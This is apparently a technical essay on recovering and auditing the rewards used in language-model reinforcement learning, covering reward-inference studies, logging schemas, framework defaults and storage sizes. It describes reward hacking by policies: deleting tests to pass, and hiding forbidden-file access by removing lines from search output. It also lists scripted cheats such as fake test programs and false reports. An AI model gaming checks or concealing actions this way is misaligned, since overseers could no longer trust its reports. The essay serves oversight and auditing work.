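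In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text and then fitted rewards to the difference between toxic and non-toxic outputs. The fitted rewards classified 84 and 89 percent of test sentences correctly. For the smaller model, they saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the fitting procedure. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic text large negative scores while others gave harmless text large positive ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because it offers a developer several plausible readings of human preferences, but it is a serious problem for an investigator who needs the one reward that training used.

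*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and narrows it with five rounds of data. A new policy trained on the first round's reward produced repetitive, broken-off text that merely avoided toxic words. With rewards from later rounds, the training curves closely followed those of a policy trained on the true reward. Helpfulness was harder to recover, and the inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer above the original model's in only about 73 percent of pairs. The distribution covers only rewards that are a weighted sum of chosen text features, so it can narrow around a wrong reward.

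The closest test of recovery comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR^3*. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on each of five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward from the model's answers alone. A second network learned to pick the trained model's answer out of a set that also contained four answers from the original model. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards and put 84 to 88 percent of pairs in the right order. (They start from the relation derived above, but their printed formula for the reward omits $\beta$, which changes its scale and not its ranking.)

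Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. These won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the originals, where identical policies would win 50 percent. Two rewards can therefore disagree about one pair in seven and still produce almost the same policy. That is good enough for finding the features behind reward hacking, which is their purpose, and they say they don't need the exact training reward. An investigator can use such methods to decide what to look for in the transcripts, but not to show when a reward was in use or what reward one episode received. All three studies also used a single fixed reward, which is the easy case.

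### Testing the estimate

The first test is to hide some surviving rewards, build the reconstruction without them, and check how well it predicts them. The hidden records should resemble the missing ones. If the log lacks steps 600 to 800, the investigator should hide another whole stretch of steps, because scattered episodes are easier to predict from their neighbours. The investigator should also check the stated error. If only 80 percent of the hidden rewards fall inside the 95 percent ranges, those ranges are too narrow.

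*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that searches for a written rubric that makes a language-model grader agree with a reward model's preferences between pairs of answers. On pairs held back from the search, the two agreed about 76 percent of the time. One rubric favored concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies", a useful clue to what the reward model had learned. But if the grader replaced a lost reward model, it would disagree with the original on about one pair in four.

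The second test compares rankings within groups as well as averages. A high correlation across a whole run can be misleading because some prompts are much easier than others. Suppose differences between prompts account for 90 percent of the variation in reward. A reconstruction that got every prompt's average right but shuffled the rewards within each group would still have a correlation of about 0.9 with the historical rewards, even though its advantages would be useless. The investigator should therefore count how many pairs within each group are in the right order and how many advantages have the right sign.

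Next, the investigator re-scores an anchor set to check that the grader hasn't changed since calibration. If anchor scores from the training run are still available, the investigator can also use them to check whether a restored grader matches the original. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many anchors.

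The last test compares the reconstructed averages with the saved training curve. Suppose the curve shows 0.418 for a step with 4,096 pass-or-fail episodes, and the reconstruction gives 0.412. The difference is

$$(0.418 - 0.412) \times 4{,}096 \approx 25 \text{ episodes}$$

or between 22 and 28 once we allow for rounding. But 25 is only the net number of disagreements. The reconstruction could have turned 325 passes into failures and 300 failures into passes, which makes 625 errors, or 15 percent of the episodes. The averages alone don't even exclude 3,399 errors. A close match is weak evidence about individual episodes, which is why this test comes after the others.

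The curve is more useful over many steps. A gap that appears at step 410 and persists suggests that the reward history is missing a change. Before drawing that conclusion, the investigator has to check how the dashboard computed its average, since the dashboard may have smoothed the values, subtracted penalties or left out filtered groups.

### What a consistent archive proves

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) audited the records of their own experiments with language models in games, mainly Connect Four. In some runs, the reward combined the result of the game with scores for individual moves, which a language model had written in advance. All 9,954 scores in the stored table match their recorded hashes, or fingerprints, as do all 60 files listed for one batch of results. For another experiment, the researchers checked 94 hashes, replayed 3,240 evaluation games (42,191 moves),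 and confirmed the outcomes with an independent program.

These checks establish that the files haven't changed since someone computed the hashes, that the moves were legal and that the recorded winners won. Anyone can recompute the win-or-loss reward of a replayed game. But the audit didn't rerun training, and several other findings show that a consistent archive can leave many questions unanswered.

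The table of scores was intact, but in one set of training runs only 34 percent of lookups found an entry. Moves without an entry received no extra reward, so an investigator who later asked the language model to score every move would credit the policy with rewards it never received.

A more serious discrepancy concerned the update itself. According to the run's summary, training multiplied each batch's loss by a signed advantage, which should have pushed the policy away from the moves in lost games. Luan and colleagues divided each logged loss by its unweighted value to find the weight. In one batch made up entirely of lost games, the advantage was −1.70, but the weight was +0.25. All 1,400 weights in those runs were positive, between 0.25 and 1.25. Training apparently taught the policy to copy a teacher's moves even from lost games, only less strongly. An investigator who recovered the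 reward and the advantage perfectly would still have reported the wrong direction for the update. The logs don't show how the code turned rewards into weights or establish that the logged loss was the one that changed the model.

Version labels also couldn't establish whether the same code had run, because the code could take its label from a setting with a default value. The earliest language-model runs were configured for ten updates, but no surviving record shows how many took place or which examples they used. Luan and colleagues list those values as unavailable instead of filling them in from later runs.

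A hash also can't show whether a file changed before someone computed the hash. In one experiment, someone rewrote the list of test positions about a minute and a half after the first results came in. The final files match their hashes, but the list may have been different before the results.

### Stating the result

A useful statement gives the result, its grade and its error together, and names the claims that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the calibration described earlier gave 0.70 for episodes with a deleted test, and the same procedure gave 0.41 for other episodes on the same tasks. The investigator could write:

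> Between steps 1 and 400, episodes in which the policy deleted a test earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.41 for other episodes on the same tasks. Both averages are **estimates** with 95 percent ranges of ±0.03, so the difference is 0.29 ± 0.04. The estimates come from a newer grader, corrected with 100 randomly logged scores for each kind of episode. For episodes with a deleted test, 48 of 50 withheld rewards fell inside their predicted ranges. The reward of any single unlogged episode is uncertain by ±0.30. No surviving record shows which episodes the trainer filtered out, so these figures describe the rewards the grader gave, not the size of the updates.

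## What to log and version so the reward can be recovered

The investigator in the last example couldn't report the size of the updates because nobody had logged which episodes the trainer filtered out. A single yes-or-no field for each episode would have been enough. Much of what an investigator has to infer when it isn't logged is just as small and easy to save during training.

### From an audit log to a reward record

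Verma lists fields for a reward-audit log, to which the training code adds one line per episode. Each line contains identifiers for the run, step, sample and dataset, a hash of the prompt, the full answer, the tool calls, and the total reward and its components. It also contains flags for parsing errors and cut-off answers, the versions of the reward code and the parser, and measures of behaviour such as the number of searches.

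The list is a good starting point, but Verma designed it for finding out which component a policy is exploiting and for re-scoring old answers when the reward code changes. Recovering the historical reward requires more information. A code version doesn't identify a learned grader, whose weights can change while its code stays the same. The list has no field for the policy version, the weights and gates that combined the components, or the exact text each grader received. It also omits the group comparison and the update, which come after the total reward is computed.

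This fuller set of fields covers those gaps:

| Question | Fields needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attempt is this? | Run, step, task version, group and episode identifiers |
| Which weights wrote it? | Policy version, or several if the policy changed partway through |
| Where and when did grading happen? | Container image, worker, time |
| What did each grader receive and return? | Grader version, exact input, full reply, random seed |
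| Did a grader fail? | Error message, and whether the code substituted a default |
| How did the scores become one reward? | Component scores, weights, gates, penalties, combined reward |
| Which episodes did the trainer compare? | Group members that survived filtering, their average and standard deviation |
| What reached the policy? | Advantage, the coefficient that multiplied the loss, whether the episode entered the update, and the reason if it didn't |

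No single process has all this information. The grading process has the scores, and the trainer has the advantage and the filters, so each should write its own entry with the same episode identifier. Separate entries also suit methods that reuse experience, because an episode used three times gets three update entries. The loss coefficient is worth logging alongside the advantage because their signs can differ. In the *LocusRL* runs, the advantage was negative for lost games while the coefficient was positive.

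For episode A, in which the policy deleted the leap-year test, the two entries might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{"entry": "grading",
 "run": "leap-07", "step": 312, "task": "date-library@1.3",
 "group": "g-5521", "episode": "A", "policy": ["step-311"],
 "image": "sha256:9f2c...", "worker": "w4",
 "graded_at": "2026-03-02T14:07:31Z",
 "components": [
   {"name": "compile_and_test", "grader": "sha256:41be...",
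    "input": "sha256:c07d...", "reply": "41 passed, exit code 0",
    "score": 1.0, "weight": 0.9, "gate": 1,
    "default_used": false, "error": null},
   {"name": "clarity", "grader": "judge-2026-01-15",
    "prompt": "sha256:77a0...", "input": "sha256:e18b...",
    "reply": "Short patch, clear names. Score: 1.0", "seed": 90417,
    "score": 1.0, "weight": 0.1, "gate": 1,
    "default_used": false, "error": null}],
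 "penalties": 0, "combined_reward": 1.00,
 "transcript": "sha256:5d3e..."}

{"entry": "update", "run": "leap-07", "update": 313, "episode": "A",
 "group_used": ["A", "B", "C", "D"],
 "group_mean": 0.51, "group_std": 0.35, "divided_by_std": false,
 "advantage": 0.49, "loss_coefficient": 0.49,
 "used": true, "excluded_because": null}
```

With these entries, an investigator can confirm the reward of 1.00 and the advantage of +0.49 without running anything. If the original suite had 42 tests, the test output "41 passed" also shows that one was missing, which the score of 1.0 does not show.

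A rollback to an earlier checkpoint can affect many episodes at once, so the developer should add one entry listing the updates it discarded. Otherwise, the original entries for those updates would still have "used" set to true.

### Names that can't come to mean something else

Most of the version fields in the example are SHA-256 hashes, which change whenever the file changes. This makes them better version labels than names like "rubric-v2", which can point to different text next month. Git commit IDs and container image digests are already hashes, though image tags are not. The developer has to hash the reward model weights, tokenizers, grading prompts, rubrics, task data and reference answers.

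A hash identifies a file but can't recreate it, so the file must be stored too. Storing each file under its hash avoids duplicates. If a million episodes used the same rubric, the archive holds one copy and a million references to it.

Code needs extra care when developers launch runs with uncommitted edits. Hu and colleagues record a "dirty flag", which shows that such edits existed. Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, saves the edits themselves in a file called code.diff, according to the company's *RL Training Outputs*. That file describes the code when training started, so a change made at step 400 still has to be recorded in the grader version logged with each later episode.

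Nobody outside the provider can hash the weights of a rented grader, and its name may be only an alias. A developer should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and save the name and other details returned with each reply. Sunkavalli kept every request and reply word for word in an append-only store, along with request numbers and service headers. The log should also include the time of each call. When the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, one of Sunkavalli's requests still succeeded 95 seconds after the first refusal, so a reward history that gives a single time for such a switch can be wrong for calls close to it.

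Append-only storage, which allows new entries but no changes or deletions, prevents a corrected score from overwriting the original. Each correction should identify the old entry and give the reason, the date and the person responsible. Sunkavalli similarly archived raw scores that fell outside the allowed scale, such as 100 where the rubric permits only multiples of 40, and used the nearest permitted value in the analysis. Training code that rounds or caps a grader's score should log both the original and the adjusted value.

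Retired graders should stay runnable. For a reward model, this means keeping the container image, weights, tokenizer, prompt template and normalisation statistics, plus perhaps a hundred stored inputs with their original scores. Re-running those inputs after every hardware or software upgrade shows whether the grader still works, while engineers can probably still repair it. Batch-invariant inference makes this check stricter, because the scores should then match exactly on the same hardware and software. A rented grader can't be kept, which is a reason to prefer one with downloadable weights when the rewards may matter later, or to save every reply if the grader is rented.

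### What open training frameworks save

Several widely used frameworks can save part of this record, but their defaults suit someone watching a run more than someone investigating it afterwards.

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the company's TRL library for training language models logs the average and standard deviation of each reward function and of the combined reward, along with the share of samples whose group had equal rewards. By default, it logs these every ten steps and sends nothing to an outside tracking service. The log_completions option, which is off by default, adds a sample of prompts and answers.

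For a pass-or-fail grader, the logged average gives the number of passes, and the standard deviation adds no information because it can be calculated from the average. Neither figure shows which episodes passed.

The default configuration in the verl framework's *Config Explanation* sends metrics to the console and to the tracking service Weights & Biases. It logs no sample answers during validation and saves no periodic checkpoints. The configuration identifies a custom reward function by its file path and function name, so a developer can edit the file without changing the configuration.

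verl can optionally save its training episodes to disk. looput (2025), a contributor to the project, added the reference answer to these files, which already held the prompt, output, score and any extra reward information. looput explains that it was hard to tell a real failure from unexpected reward model behaviour with only an output and a score. The function that writes the files still receives no grader version, group or advantage. nano-verl's *Trace Function Usage Instructions*, which copies verl's documentation, describes optional traces labelled with the training step, the sample and the attempt's number within its group. An investigator could use these labels to reconstruct the groups.

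slime is the framework behind several of the GLM models. slime's *Trace Viewer* describes an option that saves a file for each rollout (here, a batch of generated episodes) with the samples and a trace of every generation and reward-model call. The developer can load the same file again later. slime can also run only the training half of the system, which keeps the policy's episodes fixed while someone debugs the update. This is the closest of these features to a replay of the update, though it would also require the right checkpoint and code. For smaller experiments, slime provides settings and a script for fully deterministic training of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems.

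| Framework | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's TRL | Averages and standard deviations for each reward function | Sampled prompts and answers |
| verl | Metrics on the console and Weights & Biases | Prompt, output, reference answer, score and extra reward information for each episode; traces |
| slime | No saved rollout file | Samples, with traces of generation and reward-model calls, in a form the developer can reload |
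| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Rewards, metrics and step-level data for each episode; uncommitted code edits | |

A complete file of rewards may not show which answers the trainer left out of the update, so the trainer has to log those exclusions separately. When TRL generates text with the separate program vLLM, it corrects for small differences between the two programs' token probabilities. In one mode, it gives an answer no weight in the update if the ratio of the two probabilities exceeds 3. Other settings drop answers that were cut off, or answers with negative advantages that the current policy would be unlikely to write.

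Hugging Face's documentation also gives two different defaults for the mode of that correction, and verl's gives both 0.005 and 0.001 for the strength of a penalty in the reward. An investigator who uses the documentation to fill in a missing setting could therefore get it wrong. Saving the resolved configuration, with every default filled in, avoids this.

### Recomputing a reward from a signed record

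These frameworks trust the machines that write their logs. Ghosh's signed environments are designed for a policy that may tamper with the evidence, for example by faking a test run. An episode runs as follows:

1. The system starts the policy's container, the task's services and three extra containers: a signer, an "egress door" that receives all network requests, and a "fence" that blocks every other connection. The policy can't reach the signer or its key.
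2. When the policy issues a command, the program that runs it first registers the command with the signer. Afterwards it adds the exit code, the output the policy saw and a hash of every file in the workspace.
3. The egress door signs each network request before answering it, and refuses the request if it can't sign. It forwards nothing to the internet. A message to the task's chat channel gets a normal-looking reply but goes nowhere.
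4. A sensor reports each time anything opens a forbidden file, using events from the operating system's kernel, and the door signs the report.
5. When the episode ends, the system records the final state of the services and the workspace. It replaces secrets with names or hashes and exports everything as one signed bundle.
6. A verifier with no network connection checks the bundle. If the signatures don't match or part of the record is missing, the reward is 0. Otherwise a scoring script gives each requirement a 0 or a 1, and the reward is 1 only if every requirement scores 1.

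The scoring script uses no model or outside service, so recomputing the reward takes almost no compute. The bundle stores only hashes of some content, so the archive has to keep the content itself. The archive also has to keep the task's file of trusted keys and the scoring script from the version of the task that the episode used.

Recording effects as well as commands can reveal actions that are missing from the transcript. In the task about replacing a leaked key, models usually broke the rule about forbidden files late in the episode, when they searched the whole project for remaining copies of the key. The search command didn't mention the forbidden file, and some models removed that file's lines from the results. In the transcript, the model appeared to be checking its own work, but the kernel event showed that it had opened the file.

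The separate scores are also useful. On an earlier version of another task, a small Qwen model scored 0 in all three episodes, but two of its reports admitted that the tests had failed, and the signed test runs confirmed this. With only the totals, an investigator couldn't have distinguished those two episodes from dishonest ones.

Ghosh also tests each grader before release with a "release gate", in which every honest solution has to score 1 and every scripted cheat has to score 0. The published tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, including false reports, fake test programs and secrets sent out in encoded form. Most of the cheats also do the whole job properly, so only the cheating can explain the 0. Each task's two honest solutions use different methods, which helps to catch a grader that accepts only one approach. When someone finds a new exploit, it becomes another scripted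 cheat and the task gets a new version number. Any environment with a scripted runner could use a similar gate, and its saved results would show which exploits each grader version accepted.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Ghosh has released three tasks, two of which differ only by an extra paragraph of instructions. In 127 episodes on eight hardened tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the graders rewarded, but only one of those tasks is public. Nobody has trained a policy against these graders, and Ghosh warns that such a policy might find holes that ordinary episodes don't reveal. In one known hole, a program could treat the faulty test data as a special case, truthfully report that all tests passed, and score 1.

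Besides the overhead of the extra containers, each action requires sending a message to the signer and hashing the workspace. The bundle is evidence of the reward but not of the policy update, so the trainer still has to log the group, the advantage and any filtering. It also has to log the weights for the requirements, because developers can choose their own.

### How much storage a full record needs

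Take a run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 episodes per prompt:

$$1{,}000 \times 512 \times 16 = 8{,}192{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

The two entries for episode A take a little over 1 KB as plain text with full-length hashes, and compression would shrink them because many values repeat. At 1 KB per episode, the score records for the whole run take about 8 GB, less than half the 18 GB needed for one checkpoint of a nine-billion-parameter reward model.

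The text takes more. If each episode has 10,000 tokens and the system stores each token as a four-byte number, the run needs

$$8{,}192{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 328 \text{ GB}$$

This still fits on one ordinary disk. Storing token numbers also preserves the policy's exact output, provided the developer keeps the tokenizer. Saving each token's probability at four bytes doubles the total. Grader inputs need little extra space if the archive stores references to the transcript and the template, although the developer should check on a sample that these reproduce the exact text.

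Full copies of the workspace take the most storage. At 5 MB per episode they would take 41 TB, whereas 10 KB patches would take 82 GB. For most coding tasks, it makes sense to save the patch for every episode and a full copy for only a sample of episodes.

Saving storage is therefore a weak reason to leave out the scores, but a better reason to keep only some of the text when episodes are much longer than in this example, such as when agents work for hours.

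### Choosing which transcripts to keep

Verma's advice to log only a sample of training episodes works well if only the text is sampled and the scores are kept for every episode. The sample should consist of whole groups, since an investigator needs to read both answers to learn why one scored higher than the other.

A simple method is to hash each group's identifier and keep the group if the hash falls in the lowest 5 percent of the possible range. The choice can't depend on the reward, and anyone can check it later. For the run above, this keeps 25,600 groups and about 16 GB of text.

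A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would appear about 820 times in the run and about 41 times in the sample, which is enough to study it. If it occurred once in a million episodes, it would appear about eight times in the run, and the sample would miss every case about 66 percent of the time. To catch these rare cases, the developer can also keep every group in which an automatic check finds something unusual, such as an edited test or a grader error. Each saved transcript then needs a note of why the system kept it and the probability that it would be kept, so that an investigator can correct the averages.

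Automatic checks only find behaviour that someone thought to look for. Before the launch of GPT-5.1, few people would have written a check for mentions of goblins. Saving a random sample of the text lets investigators later ask questions that nobody anticipated.

### Privacy, access and retention

Training transcripts can contain users' personal information, passwords from tool output and confidential code. Replacing a secret with a hash, as Ghosh does, still lets a grader check whether two values match. But anyone can reverse the hash of a four-digit code by trying all 10,000 possibilities, so short secrets need a keyed hash, which requires a separate secret key to compute. A reward model may also give the redacted text a different score when it is re-scored later, so the record should keep the original score and note that the text has changed.

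Hu and colleagues leave user names, host names and file paths out of their evidence bundle. An investigator may need the host name to tell which worker graded an episode, so replacing it with a stable code such as "w4" is better than leaving it out. The list linking codes to machines can stay in a restricted file.

Outside auditors don't always need the text. Sunkavalli wasn't allowed to redistribute the English essays, so the published data contain scores labelled with the essays' official numbers, plus a script that checks the original file's hash. A developer could likewise give an auditor all the score records and let them read selected transcripts on the developer's systems.

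Developers can also share sampled answers by accident. TRL can upload them to an online repository, and Hugging Face warns that new repositories are public unless the developer or the organisation has chosen to make them private.

The training environments should have no access to the reward archive. It contains hidden tests and reference answers, which a policy could use to cheat, and the policy's reasoning, which developers may not want a later model to learn from. Ghosh puts a unique marker string in each copy of a task so that developers can find and remove copies from future training data. A similar marker in the archive would serve the same purpose. Graders and trainers need permission to add entries, but nobody who maintains the reward code should be able to change old ones.

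It makes sense to keep the score records for as long as any model descended from the run is in use. This includes models trained on the run's outputs, since a habit can pass to them through imitation. The text can be kept for less time. If the archive stores it separately from the scores, a developer can delete one person's data and still keep the rewards.

### What to keep first

If a developer can keep only some of these items, the best order of priority depends on how much storage each item needs and whether anything else could replace it. The sizes below are for the same run of 8.2 million episodes.

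| Priority | What to keep | Approximate size | Why it has this place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifiers, component scores, weights, gates and default flags | 1.6 GB | A later re-run may not reproduce a random score or a temporary fault |
| 2 | Group members used, advantage, loss coefficient and reason for any exclusion | 0.8 GB | Without them, a known reward may have had an unknown effect |
| 3 | Version references, with the code, prompts and configurations they identify | 1 GB or more | They make every later re-score interpretable |
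| 4 | Text of a random 5 percent of groups | 16 GB | Investigators need it to connect rewards with behaviour |
| 5 | Full replies from language-model graders, at 2 KB each | 16 GB | They help to explain strange scores and reveal parsing errors |
| 6 | Runnable graders and environment images | 18 GB per nine-billion-parameter checkpoint | They allow new tests on old episodes |
| 7 | The remaining text | 312 GB | It captures rare behaviour |
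| 8 | Token probabilities and full workspace copies | 328 GB and 41 TB | Few questions require them for every episode |

The order of priority depends on the grader. If the whole reward comes from a deterministic test suite, rerunning the suite on the policy's patches can reproduce a lost score, so the environment image ranks higher. If the grader is a rented model, a lost score can't be replaced, so the model's replies rank higher.

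Developers can test the archive during the run. Each week, someone could pick 20 random episodes and try to recompute their rewards from the stored files, without using the logged values. If a rubric is missing or a container no longer starts, the people who built it can probably still fix the problem.
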